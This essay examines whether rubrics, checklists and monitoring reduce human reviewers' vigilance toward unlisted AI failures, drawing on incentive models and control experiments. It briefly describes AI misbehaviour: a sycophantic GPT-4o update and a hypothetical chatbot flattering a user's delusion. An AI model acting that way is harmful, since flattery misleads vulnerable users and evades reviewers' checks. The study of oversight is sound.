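# Can detailed rubrics make human reviewers of AI less vigilant?

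## How people review AI systems, and three ways rules could reduce their vigilance

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. An overseer is anyone who rates, tests, checks or approves what an AI system produces or does.

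Much of this work follows written procedures. A rubric is a set of criteria that a reviewer must use to score or label each item, and a checklist is a list of points that a reviewer must confirm one by one. Employers may add monitoring, such as time tracking or hidden test items. These tools direct reviewers to faults that somebody thought of in advance. They may also reduce vigilance, the readiness to notice rare faults over a long period of review, mainly for faults that nobody wrote down. Few researchers have tested this directly on people who review AI, so most of the evidence comes from related kinds of work.

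### Four kinds of overseer

Annotators rate or label AI outputs, and developers use their judgments to train or evaluate models. In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), for instance, annotators read AI answers to patients' questions about a hospital stay alongside the clinical note. They judged whether each answer addressed the question and used the note's evidence properly, and whether any outside medical knowledge was appropriate. A physician reviewed each annotator's ratings of the first five responses and corrected misreadings of the rubric.

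Red-teamers attack a model to bring out harmful behaviour before someone else does. A typical task is to talk to a chatbot until it gives dangerous advice. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and the rest automated. Some instructions were little more than "make the AI behave badly", while others named one risk area and gave a taxonomy of its subcategories. Human testers also often received rules about what not to do.

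A newer group of reviewers checks the work of AI agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of only answering questions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants asked a coding agent for a single Python function and then decided whether the result was ready to hand off. They could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code also had to pass a set of automatic checks, which the researchers told participants covered only basic functionality.

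Release reviewers decide whether a new model can go out to the public. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT updates went through tests on fixed datasets, safety evaluations that could block a launch, red-teaming for the riskier models, and then a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to each model in what the company calls "vibe checks", which relied on judgment and taste. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most severe risks. Company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

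### Why the procedures exist

Annotators probably follow the most detailed procedures. The buyer of preference data and the firm that supplies the annotators agree on what Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls "intricate documents", full of corner cases and priorities. One reason for the detail is to help reviewers agree, since a score is of little use if it depends on who gave it. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), two annotators judged whether AI-generated pictures of objects were culturally appropriate. They agreed on 88% of the pictures of a braille notetaker but only 64% of those of a guide cane. One criterion required the cane to have "sections" of white, and one annotator took the plural to mean at least two. The natural fix is to make the criterion more exact, and rubrics grow through fixes like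 this.

Raters who work from detailed guidance can agree very closely. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, two lay raters used scoring anchors and worked examples after a comprehension check. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 on two scales and 0.79 on the third. At the start of the project's general manual, raters are told that annotation which departs from the guidelines "will not be accepted". High agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct, however, because both raters may overlook the same fault.

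Rubrics also allow review at scale. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, breaks each judgment into small items. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each item has one criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the response met the criterion. People or models can apply these items to thousands of conversations and compare systems scored on the same ones. Red-teaming lacks a common standard. According to Feffer and colleagues, two exercises said to test the same system for the same kind of harm may have instructions that share almost no properties.

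For release reviewers, the most pressing reason for written rules is accountability, because outsiders can examine a document far more easily than a reviewer's intuition. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers four categories of severe risk (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control) and commits the company to documenting why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

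People judge AI answers more accurately with a good rubric than with a bad one. In *RubricBench* (2026), human evaluators picked the better of two answers 92.0% of the time with rubrics that people had written, and 61.0% of the time when restricted to rubrics that a model had generated. A poor rubric can therefore mislead capable reviewers. But every evaluator had a rubric in both conditions, so the results don't show how well they would have done without one.

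### Listed and unlisted failures

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are sending him coded messages through his radio, and that only he can understand them. The chatbot replies warmly, correctly explaining how radio transmission works, praising him for perceiving what others miss, and suggesting that he keep a log of the messages. A rater scores the reply on a rubric with two criteria, accuracy and tone. The technical facts are right and the tone is kind, so the reply earns full marks even though it encourages a delusion.

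A listed failure is a fault that the reviewer's instructions name or describe. A wrong radio frequency in the reply would have been one. The flattery is an unlisted failure because no criterion mentions it, but it would be listed if the instructions had a line about validating false beliefs. A reviewer engaged in open search, who looks for anything wrong without a list, has no listed failures to find.

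Lambert notes that the criteria people think to give annotators often leave out sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT‑4o markedly more sycophantic. Sycophancy had not been an explicit item in the hands-on testing, but staff had been discussing the risk for some time, so the failure was not novel in the sense of being unforeseen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports failures that the company calls novel. Staff using a long-running model internally encountered behaviour that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access.

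### Three routes to crowding out

A rubric that doesn't mention delusions is incomplete, and its writers can add a line about them. A stronger claim is that crowding out occurs, meaning that added rules, monitoring or incentives cause reviewers to make less discretionary effort (effort beyond what anyone requires or checks), or to pay less attention to unlisted failures, than they otherwise would. This could happen to the rater of the radio conversation in at least three ways.

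A detailed rubric may make a reviewer less motivated to put in effort. Before the rubric arrived, she read every reply to the end and wrote a note when something bothered her, because she cared about the work. Psychologists call this willingness to do a task for its own sake intrinsic motivation. The rubric comes with a timer and a warning that nonconforming work will be rejected. She may conclude that her employer distrusts her or simply wants the boxes filled in, and do only that. If she does lose motivation, we would expect her to take less care wherever nobody checks her work, including on the accuracy criterion.

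The reviewer may instead stay motivated but shift her effort towards what is scored. She has a few minutes for each reply, and only accuracy and tone count towards her record, so wondering about the man's state of mind leaves her less time to check the facts about radio. Her total effort and her scores on the listed criteria might even rise while the unscored part of the job goes undone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) addresses a version of this problem when it recommends removing productivity targets and performance metrics that discourage scrutiny, such as targets for output volume.

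The third possibility is that the list narrows what the rater notices, even when she is neither reluctant nor short of time. She is looking for false statements and rude phrases, so she reads the sentence that praises the man's gift, finds it neither false nor rude, and moves on without noticing anything wrong. Similarly, Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming instructions implicitly limit the harms an exercise can uncover, and that overly specific instructions may confine testers to a narrow range of risks.

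The three mechanisms call for different remedies. Giving reviewers trust and autonomy might restore lost motivation. Paying them for faults they find outside the rubric should draw back diverted effort, but it would do much less for reviewers who don't notice those faults. Economists have formal models of the first two mechanisms, and psychologists have studied the third, the narrowing of attention, in the laboratory.

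Rubrics may well make reviewers more vigilant instead. A rubric can speed up the routine part of a review, leaving more attention for the rest, and it can teach a novice what a fault looks like. A rater with no guidance might also give the radio reply full marks, just because it is polite.

### Fatigue and over-trust

Reviewers miss things for reasons unrelated to rubrics. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they cannot sustain vigilance. If the radio reply is the four-hundredth a reviewer has read that day, tiredness alone could explain why they missed a problem in it.

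Over-trust in automation is a separate problem. Research has long found that people become complacent when machines are reliable, and that they defer to a machine's recommendation when they could look for evidence themselves. One of the twelve AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described examining the system's work at first and then paying less attention: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This person was describing everyday use, with no rubric or supervisor involved.

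Fatigue should grow with hours on the task, and over-trust should grow with a run of correct outputs. Both should also occur under open search, but rubrics may make them worse, because repetitive scoring is tiring and a row of passed checks is reassuring. If a company introduced a rubric and later found its reviewers missing more errors, it could not tell from that alone whether the cause was the rubric, reviewer fatigue, or more convincing models.

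### Measuring what reviewers catch

Two numbers are needed to describe a reviewer's performance:

- Hit rate = faulty items that the reviewer flags ÷ all faulty items
- False-alarm rate = sound items that the reviewer flags ÷ all sound items

The hit rate alone is easy to inflate, since a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which AI models reviewed changes to scientific software, some with deliberately planted defects. In total, 47 of the planted defects reached the review stage, along with 69 sound changes. The model chosen as reviewer rejected 46 of the 47 defects, a hit rate of 98%, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 sound changes, a false-alarm rate of 58%. In two of the 46 cases where it rejected a defective change, it did so for a reason other than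 the planted defect. A careful study therefore counts a hit only when the reviewer identifies the actual fault.

Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to oversight, combines the two rates to measure a reviewer's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones separately from the reviewer's readiness to flag items. The usual measure of ability is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, reviewers in open search might flag 60% of the delusion-flattering replies and 20% of the sound ones, while reviewers with a rubric flag 40% and 9%. The rubric group catches a third fewer bad replies, but d′ is about 1.1 in both groups, so the rubric has made people more reluctant to flag without changing their ability to tell bad replies from sound ones. The remedy would be to encourage flagging rather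 than to train reviewers to spot faults.

### The comparison that would answer the question

An experiment could directly test whether rubrics crowd out attention to other failures. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to use a rubric or search openly, and give both groups the same conversations, pay and time. Most conversations would be sound, but a few would contain failures planted by the researchers. The rubric would list some of these, like the wrong radio frequency, but not others, like the flattered delusion. Researchers would then compare the groups' hit rates for listed and unlisted failures, and their false-alarm rates. If the rubric crowded out attention, the rubric group would have a lower hit rate for unlisted failures. The false-alarm rates would help show whether the rubric had changed reviewers' ability to tell failures from sound conversations or only their readiness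 to flag. A gain on listed failures could still make the rubric worth having, depending on how much harm each kind of failure does.

Faults left out of the rubric might be harder to spot than those it lists, so the researchers should write two rubrics and swap which faults each one names. Reviewers in the open-search group will flag real faults that nobody planted, so someone who does not know which group a flag came from must judge whether it is a false alarm. To tell the three routes apart, the researchers would need to record the time spent on each item and add a group that gets the same rubric plus a bonus for finding any fault outside it. If the bonus led reviewers to catch the faults that the original rubric group missed, diverted effort would be a better explanation than narrowed attention.

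Dissanayake and colleagues carried out part of this design. They planted some defects that passed the automatic checks and others that failed them, and recorded which ones people caught. But everyone in their study worked with checks, so there was no open-search group for comparison. The full experiment would also have a limit. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, so planted faults can measure attention to what a list leaves out, but are only a proxy for failures that nobody has foreseen.

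## What economic models of effort predict

A reviewer with a few minutes for each AI reply has to decide how to spend them. Economists have studied this sort of choice for decades, because most employers can measure only part of what they want from a worker. Later work builds on the model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), in which the principal is an employer and the agent is a worker, not an AI. One of their main examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics of such pay feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out. A reviewer with a rubric is in much the same position and might neglect failures the rubric doesn't list.

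### A reviewer with two tasks

Let e1 be the reviewer's effort on listed checks and e2 her effort on open search. Effort costs her time and tedium, and a simple way to write the cost is:

cost = ½(e1² + e2²) + γ·e1·e2

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. The number γ (gamma) lies between −1 and 1 and describes how the two tasks interact. If γ is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, for example because both must be done in the same few minutes. If γ is negative, work on one makes the other easier. For instance, checking the facts about radio might force a rater to read the whole reply closely, which would make her more likely to notice the sentence praising the man's gift.

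She also gets some satisfaction from the work itself (her intrinsic motivation), b1 for each unit of listed checking and b2 for each unit of open search. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. If b2 were zero, she would do no open search in the first place (unless γ were negative), and a rubric would have nothing to crowd out. The employer pays a bonus of a1 for each unit of listed checking and nothing for open search, which it cannot measure.

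The reviewer chooses e1 and e2 to make this as large as possible:

(a1 + b1)·e1 + b2·e2 − ½(e1² + e2²) − γ·e1·e2

Her fixed wage doesn't appear because it is the same whatever she does. At the best choice, the last unit of each kind of effort brings her exactly what it costs. Differentiating with respect to e1 and then e2 gives the two first-order conditions:

- a1 + b1 = e1 + γ·e2
- b2 = e2 + γ·e1

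Solving them together, for cases where both efforts are positive, gives:

- e1 = (a1 + b1 − γ·b2) / (1 − γ²)
- e2 = (b2 − γ·(a1 + b1)) / (1 − γ²)

The table works through some cases. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real group of reviewers.

| Case | γ | a1 | b1 | b2 | Listed checks (e1) | Open search (e2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing tasks, no bonus | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
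| Competing tasks, bonus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Competing tasks, bonus, weaker motivation to search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.47 | 0.07 |
| Independent tasks, no bonus | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Independent tasks, bonus | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Tasks that help each other, no bonus | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tasks that help each other, bonus | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

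When the tasks compete, the bonus halves open search even though the reviewer cares about it as much as before. Her total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so she would look more diligent to an employer who tracked hours or rubric scores. If the control also lowers b2 from 1 to 0.8, open search falls to a tenth of its original level, but total effort is still higher than it was without the bonus. The bonus does not reduce open search when the tasks are independent, and it increases open search when they complement each other. The bonus's effect on open search therefore depends heavily on γ, which probably varies with the job. A tight time limit per item should raise γ.

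The model predicts a similar result for the many reviewers who must complete a rubric but get no bonus for it. If the employer fixes listed checking at some required level, only the second condition applies, and open search is b2 minus γ times that level. With γ at 0.5, a requirement of 1.33 reduces open search to 0.33, as the bonus did. But a good rubric may also make the required checks quicker. If those checks took only 0.4 units of effort, open search would rise to 0.8, which is more than the reviewer did with no rubric. In this model, a mandatory rubric reduces open search only if it adds more work than it saves.

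### When a bonus is worth its cost

Losing some open search can be a price worth paying. With the cost function above, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes:

a1 = (B1 − γ·B2) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − γ²))

Here B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of an extra unit of listed checking and of open search, r is the reviewer's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of error in measuring listed checks. If γ is 0.5, both kinds of work are worth 1 a unit, and the employer measures listed checks perfectly, the best bonus is 0.5, which is the bonus that halved open search in the table. If open search is instead worth twice as much per unit as listed checking, the best bonus is zero, however accurate the measurement.

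Holmstrom and Milgrom get a more extreme result for a builder renovating a house. They assume the builder can switch effort freely between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and care and courtesy, which the owner can't. They also assume the job is worth nothing without some care. On a fixed wage, the builder is content to do a certain amount of work and divide it as the owner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time draws all the builder's effort into that, so the best contract has no bonus.

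How far this applies to AI review depends on whether the work is worthless without its unmeasured part. Annotators' labels on listed criteria are useful for training a model even if the annotators looked for nothing else. A release review that ignored every unlisted failure would be much closer to worthless, as in the builder's case.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer who can split many small tasks between two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest to measure. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. For AI review, this would mean having one person score the rubric and another look for problems without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by taking less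 care.

### Why control might lower motivation

The fall in b2 from 1 to 0.8 was only an assumption. The best-known argument for it is the crowding theory associated with the economist Bruno Frey. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2001) argues that payments or punishments may undermine intrinsic motivation, and under other conditions may strengthen it. For the reviewer, this means that b1 and b2 themselves change with the control. A bonus could then reward listed checking while weakening her own motivation to do it. If a bonus of 0.1 lowered b1 by 0.2, she would do less listed checking, while a bonus of 0.5 would more than make up for the same loss. *The Crowding-Out of Work Ethics*, which analyses contracts under this kind of link, finds that an employer can sometimes do better with no economic incentives at all.

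#### Control as bad news about the job

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, wanted to explain the loss of motivation instead of assuming it. In their model the employer knows something that the worker doesn't, such as how tedious the job is. The employer moves first and chooses a bonus. The worker has a rough impression of the job, sees the bonus, and asks himself why the employer offered it. An employer who knows that the job is tedious has more reason to fear that the worker will be reluctant, and so tends to offer more. The worker understands this and treats a large bonus as bad news. He goes ahead only if

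chance of success × (value of success to him + bonus) ≥ his estimate of the cost.

The bonus raises the left side, but it also raises his estimate on the right.

In the short run the bonus still increases effort, because otherwise the employer would not offer it. The damage comes later, because the worker keeps his lower opinion of the job after the bonus stops and may extend it to similar jobs.

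This effect can also appear immediately, wherever nobody is checking. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of a teenager whose parents strictly forbid smoking. The threat of punishment deters him when they could catch him, but the strictness of the ban makes smoking more tempting when they can't. Similarly, nobody can catch a reviewer who neglects to look for failures the rubric doesn't list. The timer and the threat of rejected work push her to finish the rubric, but nothing offsets her lower opinion of the job when she does work outside it.

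The same reasoning applies when the employer knows more than the worker about the worker's ability. If managers leave their best people alone, a worker who is closely supervised has reason to think he is not one of them. Help can have the same effect if it makes more difference to weak workers than to strong ones. A long rubric with worked examples is a form of help, so a reviewer who receives one might conclude that her manager doubts her judgment.

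Bénabou and Tirole set two conditions for crowding out. The employer must know something relevant that the worker doesn't, and must be more inclined to use the control when the news is bad. They suspect that the first condition fails in many workplaces, where everyone with the same job description has the same contract and knows roughly what the job involves. Raters can infer much less about themselves from an annotation manual that goes to thousands of people than from a rubric that a manager imposes on their team alone after a disappointing month.

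The second condition can also fail, and control then raises motivation. When a company promotes a manager to run a new project and ties her pay to its results, the performance pay comes with a sign of trust. Rewards not promised in advance may also encourage people, because they show that the employer valued the work. An unexpected bonus for a reviewer who finds an unlisted failure should therefore affect motivation differently from a published payment for each fault.

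Their model also implies that evidence from ordinary workplaces can mislead, because employers offer the strongest incentives where they expect the least effort. Someone comparing workplaces might therefore find that strong incentives go with poor effort, even if every incentive had helped. Similarly, AI companies may give their strictest rubrics to their least careful reviewers, so poor vigilance among those reviewers would not show that the rubrics caused it.

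#### Control as a sign of what others do

Bénabou and Tirole's explanation requires a job that some people might enjoy. Sliwka's (2007) explanation, in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm*, works even if everyone dislikes the job. In his model, some workers are always selfish and some are always fair, meaning they care somewhat about the employer's interests. The rest are conformists, who behave fairly only if they believe that most of the workers with fixed attitudes are fair. The employer knows how common fairness is because she has seen many workers before, and she chooses whether to trust or control her workers. If she chooses control, conformists take this as a sign that most people are selfish, and they become selfish too.

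An employer's trust is a credible signal of what she believes about workers only because trusting them is risky. Suppose a fair worker is worth 9 to the employer under trust and 10 under control, while a selfish worker is worth 0 under trust and 4 under control. An employer who knew each worker's type would control all of them. Now suppose 30% of workers are conformists, who act fairly under trust and selfishly under control. If 80% of the others are fair, the employer expects 7.74 per worker from trust and 7.36 from control, so she trusts. If only 20% are fair, she expects 3.96 from trust and 4.84 from control, so she controls. Workers can therefore infer something from her choice about how common she thinks fair workers are.

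This result holds only if conformists are neither too rare nor too common. If 10% of workers are conformists, even the optimistic employer prefers control. If 50% are, even the pessimistic employer would choose trust to win them over, so workers would no longer have a reason to read trust as good news.

In Sliwka's model, control can make conformists fairer if it drives selfish workers to quit and conformists look to their own colleagues rather than to people in general. This requires that fair workers don't mind the control enough to leave. Sliwka also expects the signal to matter less where workers can see how hard their colleagues try, so it would affect annotators who work alone from home more than a release team that shares an office.

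#### Control and the wish to impress

*Pride and Prejudice* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2008) models people who work hard partly because they want others to think well of them, and who care more about some people's opinions than others'. In this model, an employer who relies on control systems or financial incentives shows that she is not worth impressing, so morale falls. The model can also explain why unconditionally high pay motivates people and why they work harder for an employer with a mission.

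Sliwka objected to an earlier version of this idea, which was meant to explain why people in an anonymous laboratory experiment worked less under a minimum requirement. He doubted that participants could have been trying to win the esteem of someone they never met. His objection is weaker for release reviewers, whose managers know them by name, than for crowdworkers identified only by an account number. If a regulator imposed the control, the reviewers would have no reason to think less of their employer.

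Employers can also try to raise motivation directly. *Motivational Investments and Financial Incentives* (Ghatak and Wahhaj, 2024) models a firm that can invest in "guilt", which makes workers feel worse about departing from a prescribed level of effort, or in "inspiration", which makes effort less burdensome to them. Inspiration looks more promising for open search, since it is hard to prescribe how much searching a reviewer should do.

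### Telling the explanations apart

The models disagree about who should react to a control, which work should suffer, and what should happen when the control ends.

| Explanation | Who reacts | Which work suffers | After the control ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted effort (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Anyone for whom listed checks and open search compete | Open search, while listed checks increase | Open search recovers at once |
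| Bad news about the job or one's ability (Bénabou and Tirole) | People unsure of the job or of themselves | The same and similar work, especially where nobody checks | Effort stays below its old level |
| Norms (Sliwka) | Conformists who don't know how others behave | Any effort that mainly benefits the employer | Effort probably stays low until they learn more about others |
| Esteem (Ellingsen and Johannesson) | People who wanted this employer's good opinion | Effort meant to impress the employer | Effort probably stays low while their view of the employer does |

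The last entries for norms and esteem are inferences from the logic of the models.

Behavior after the control ends may be the easiest of these to observe. In the worked example, removing the bonus returns open search to 0.67 if the reviewer's motivation never changed. If b2 stays at 0.8, open search recovers only to 0.40, and listed checking settles at 0.80. Asking reviewers how interesting they find the work would also help, because, as Bénabou and Tirole point out, diverted effort cannot explain why people report less interest in a task after being paid to do it.

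Another test would vary how reviewers think their rubric was chosen. Researchers could give two groups the same rubric, telling one that an experienced manager picked it for them and the other that it was drawn at random. If rubrics do harm by diverting effort, the harm should be the same in both groups. The other three explanations predict more harm in the first group, because reviewers can't learn the manager's views from a random draw. In a similar experiment with wage contracts, reported in *Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (2013), people on a fixed wage worked nearly 50% harder when the person who chose it had information about how others had behaved than when that person had none. An experiment that assigns rubrics at random, and tells reviewers so, may therefore underestimate the harm that the same rubrics do when a manager chooses them.

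The type of work is a weaker guide to the cause. In a model by Ishida, an economist at Osaka University, control is most likely to crowd out motivation on complex and interesting tasks. This suggests that controls should do more harm to red-teaming than to rating short answers. But much of what makes a good red-teamer is also hard to measure, so the same pattern could appear because people shift their effort toward what is measured.

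### What the models leave out

All these models treat reviewing as a matter of how much effort people make and where they direct it. The worked example leaves out fatigue and anything a reviewer might learn from the rubric. It also doesn't link effort to results, so it can't be used to predict how many failures a reviewer with e2 at 0.33 would catch, or how many sound replies she would wrongly flag.

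The most important omission is attention in the psychological sense. Holmstrom and Milgrom often use the word, but they mean the time and effort a worker knowingly assigns to each task. If a list has narrowed what a rater notices, a larger b2 or a smaller a1 might not help her.

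## Experiments and workplace studies that add controls to paid work

Economists can test whether a control lowers motivation by adding one to some people's paid work but not to others', then comparing what the two groups do. Most of these experiments measure effort, which is easier to observe than attention. Many build on a game that students played in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). The paper found that an employer could do worse by setting a minimum requirement than by setting none.

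### A minimum requirement that backfired

Two people play the game anonymously. The agent plays the worker and starts with 120 points. The agent can give any number of them to the principal, who plays the employer and receives two points for each one given. Giving stands in for effort, because the worker gives something up that is worth more to the employer. Before the agent decides, the principal either leaves the choice free or requires a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Each agent states in advance how much they would give in either case, so the researchers can compare the same person's generosity with and without the control.

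According to the summary of the results in *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010), a clear majority of agents gave less under a minimum of 5 or 10 points than they gave when free to choose, and principals who imposed either minimum earned less on average. If all agents had been selfish, they would have given nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so principals would always have earned more by imposing one. At 20 points, about as many agents raised their gift as lowered it, and the control made no significant difference to principals' earnings. Most principals anticipated the reaction and chose not to impose a minimum of 5 or 10. When Kosfeld and Falk asked agents how they felt about the control, most of those who had reacted badly described it as a sign of distrust.

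The minimum makes some agents give more and others give less. Suppose Ann would freely give nothing and Ben would give 30 points. With a minimum of 10, Ann gives 10. If Ben resents the minimum and gives only 15, the principal ends up 5 points worse off, even though both agents have met the requirement. Ben's reaction is a simple case of crowding out. Economists call it a hidden cost of control because anyone who assumes that workers are selfish wouldn't think to look for it.

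Later experiments also found a hidden cost, but usually a smaller one. Ploner and colleagues repeated the 5-point and 10-point games with 364 students in Jena and Trento, using a slightly modified version of the original software. Some agents gave less when a minimum was imposed, but this rarely outweighed the increase in what the others gave. Ploner and colleagues concluded that the large losses in the original study reflected the characteristics of its participants. Schnedler and Vadovic (2007), in *Legitimacy of Control*, ran the 10-point game in Mannheim. The hidden cost was 6.88 points per agent and the direct gain was 8.31, so the control raised the average gift by about 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

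They also asked their participants how motivated they would feel in several imagined workplaces. The participants reported clearly lower motivation in workplaces with controls, although they had reacted only mildly when real money was at stake. The researchers then ran the game with 228 more students, who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and this time the controls did more harm than good. People seem to object more to a control when objecting is free. If annotators say in a survey that a new rubric has lowered their motivation, that alone doesn't show that they have become less careful.

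### When workers accept a control

Kosfeld and Falk also ran a version in which the 10-point minimum always applied and the principal could not choose whether to impose it. The negative reaction disappeared. Agents had apparently objected to the principal's decision to restrict them rather than to the restriction itself. This fits the models in which a control lowers motivation because it reveals the employer's opinion of the worker.

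Schnedler and Vadovic looked for conditions under which people accept a control that someone chose to impose. They conjectured that a worker is more likely to find a control legitimate if it isn't aimed only at him, or if it protects something the employer already owns. To test the first idea, they ran a version with a 50% chance that a computer would take the agent's place and give as little as possible. The principal had to decide whether to impose a minimum without knowing whether she faced the person or the computer, so imposing it was not an insult to the person. To test the second, they gave the principal 20 points of her own, which an unrestricted agent could take, so the minimum only prevented theft.

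| Version of the game | Agents who gave less under control | Average reaction to control, in points given | Principals who imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 10-point game | 37% | −6.88 | 23 of 33 |
| A computer might replace the agent | 9% | −2.06 | 32 of 33 |
| The minimum prevents theft | 11% | +6.11 | 32 of 36 |

The average reaction excludes the amount that the minimum forced agents to give. It was positive in the theft version only because one person gave everything under control and nothing without it. Without this person, the average was negative, but the hidden cost was still significantly lower than in the ordinary game. In the journal version, Schnedler and Vadovic (2011) describe a control as legitimate if it prevents antisocial behaviour.

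Surprise may explain part of the difference. In the ordinary game, 28 of 32 agents expected the principal to impose the minimum, while all 33 expected it when a computer might replace them. Agents can't learn much about a principal's opinion from a control they expect every principal to use.

How a control is set also seems to matter. *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements* (Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2020) reports that Kessler and Leider (2016) found that agents held back effort only when the principal imposed the control unilaterally and it burdened the agent more than the principal.

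These results fit Bénabou and Tirole's model, which predicts that a rubric given to all AI reviewers discourages them less than one imposed on a few. A platform could also explain that some accounts submit random labels, which would make its rubric more like the minimum in the game with the computer. But seeing a rubric as legitimate can only keep reviewers from resenting it, not from diverting their effort or narrowing their attention.

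#### Close and distant employers

Frey, the economist behind crowding theory, argued that controls do more harm where employers and workers are close, because close relationships build the intrinsic motivation that controls can destroy. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer tested a mild form of this idea by running a similar game in a laboratory and over the internet with students from the same pool. Agents chose an effort level from 1 to 10, and principals could require a minimum of 2 or 3.

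Agents gave more effort under a higher minimum both in the laboratory and online, but control worked better online. When principals set no minimum, laboratory agents gave more than online agents, so principals in the laboratory had more voluntary effort to lose by setting one. Even in the laboratory, principals earned the most by choosing the highest minimum.

Two anonymous settings differ much less than a crowdworker's situation differs from a colleague's. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer describe an earlier experiment by Dickinson and Villeval (2008) that came closer to the latter contrast by letting some pairs talk face to face for five minutes. Tighter monitoring crowded out effort only in these pairs, and even there its disciplining effect was larger than the crowding out. If AI companies are similar, strict procedures risk more goodwill among release reviewers who know their managers than among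 annotators who have never met theirs.

Sliwka's model suggested that isolated workers would react more strongly, since they can't see how hard others try. The laboratory participants made their choices in private cubicles and couldn't see others' effort either, so the experiment doesn't test his prediction.

### A cap on skipped pictures

In the experiment that most resembles data annotation, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) hired 693 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, to extract information from pictures of lacrosse matches. The workers did not know they were in a study.

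Workers first stated whether each picture was clear enough to read. If it was, they filled in five pieces of information according to written coding guidelines; otherwise, they went on to the next picture. Each set of 20 contained two pictures that were too blurred to read. Of the other 18, some were quick to code and others required a long search.

All workers first did one set of 20 pictures for a flat dollar, and the employer promised to accept any work. They could have declared every picture unreadable and still been paid. The employer then offered them a second set for another dollar. Herz and Zihlmann randomly gave 350 workers the same terms as before. They told the other 343 that a computer would count the pictures they declared unreadable, and that anyone who declared more than 8 would get nothing.

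Workers could easily evade this cap by declaring a picture readable and typing in anything. The researchers made it weak on purpose, because a control that stopped shirking would have raised output, and that gain could have masked any loss of motivation.

Workers without the cap got 0.8 fewer pictures right in the second set than in the first, and workers with it got 1.5 fewer. The difference of 0.7 pictures is 5.5% of what the capped workers would otherwise have got right. Yet the capped workers improved on the behaviour the employer was counting, skipping 0.8 fewer readable pictures, compared with 0.5 fewer in the other group. They also coded 16.8% more pictures wrongly than they would have without the cap.

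Based on these figures, workers on average skipped about 0.3 fewer pictures and got one more wrong. Most of the additional errors therefore replaced correct answers rather than skips. A manager who tracked only skips would have thought the cap was working.

#### Who lost motivation, and on which pictures

Herz and Zihlmann used the time workers spent on the first set as a sign of motivation, because anyone who finished early could earn money elsewhere. They then divided the workers into halves by this measure and the readable pictures into thirds by difficulty.

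| Workers or pictures | Change in correct output due to the cap |
|---|---|
| All workers, all pictures | −5.5% |
| Workers who had spent more time on the first set | −8.7% |
| Workers who had spent less time on it | No significant change |
| Easiest third of pictures | No significant change |
| Middle third | −8.3% |
| Hardest third | −20.5% |

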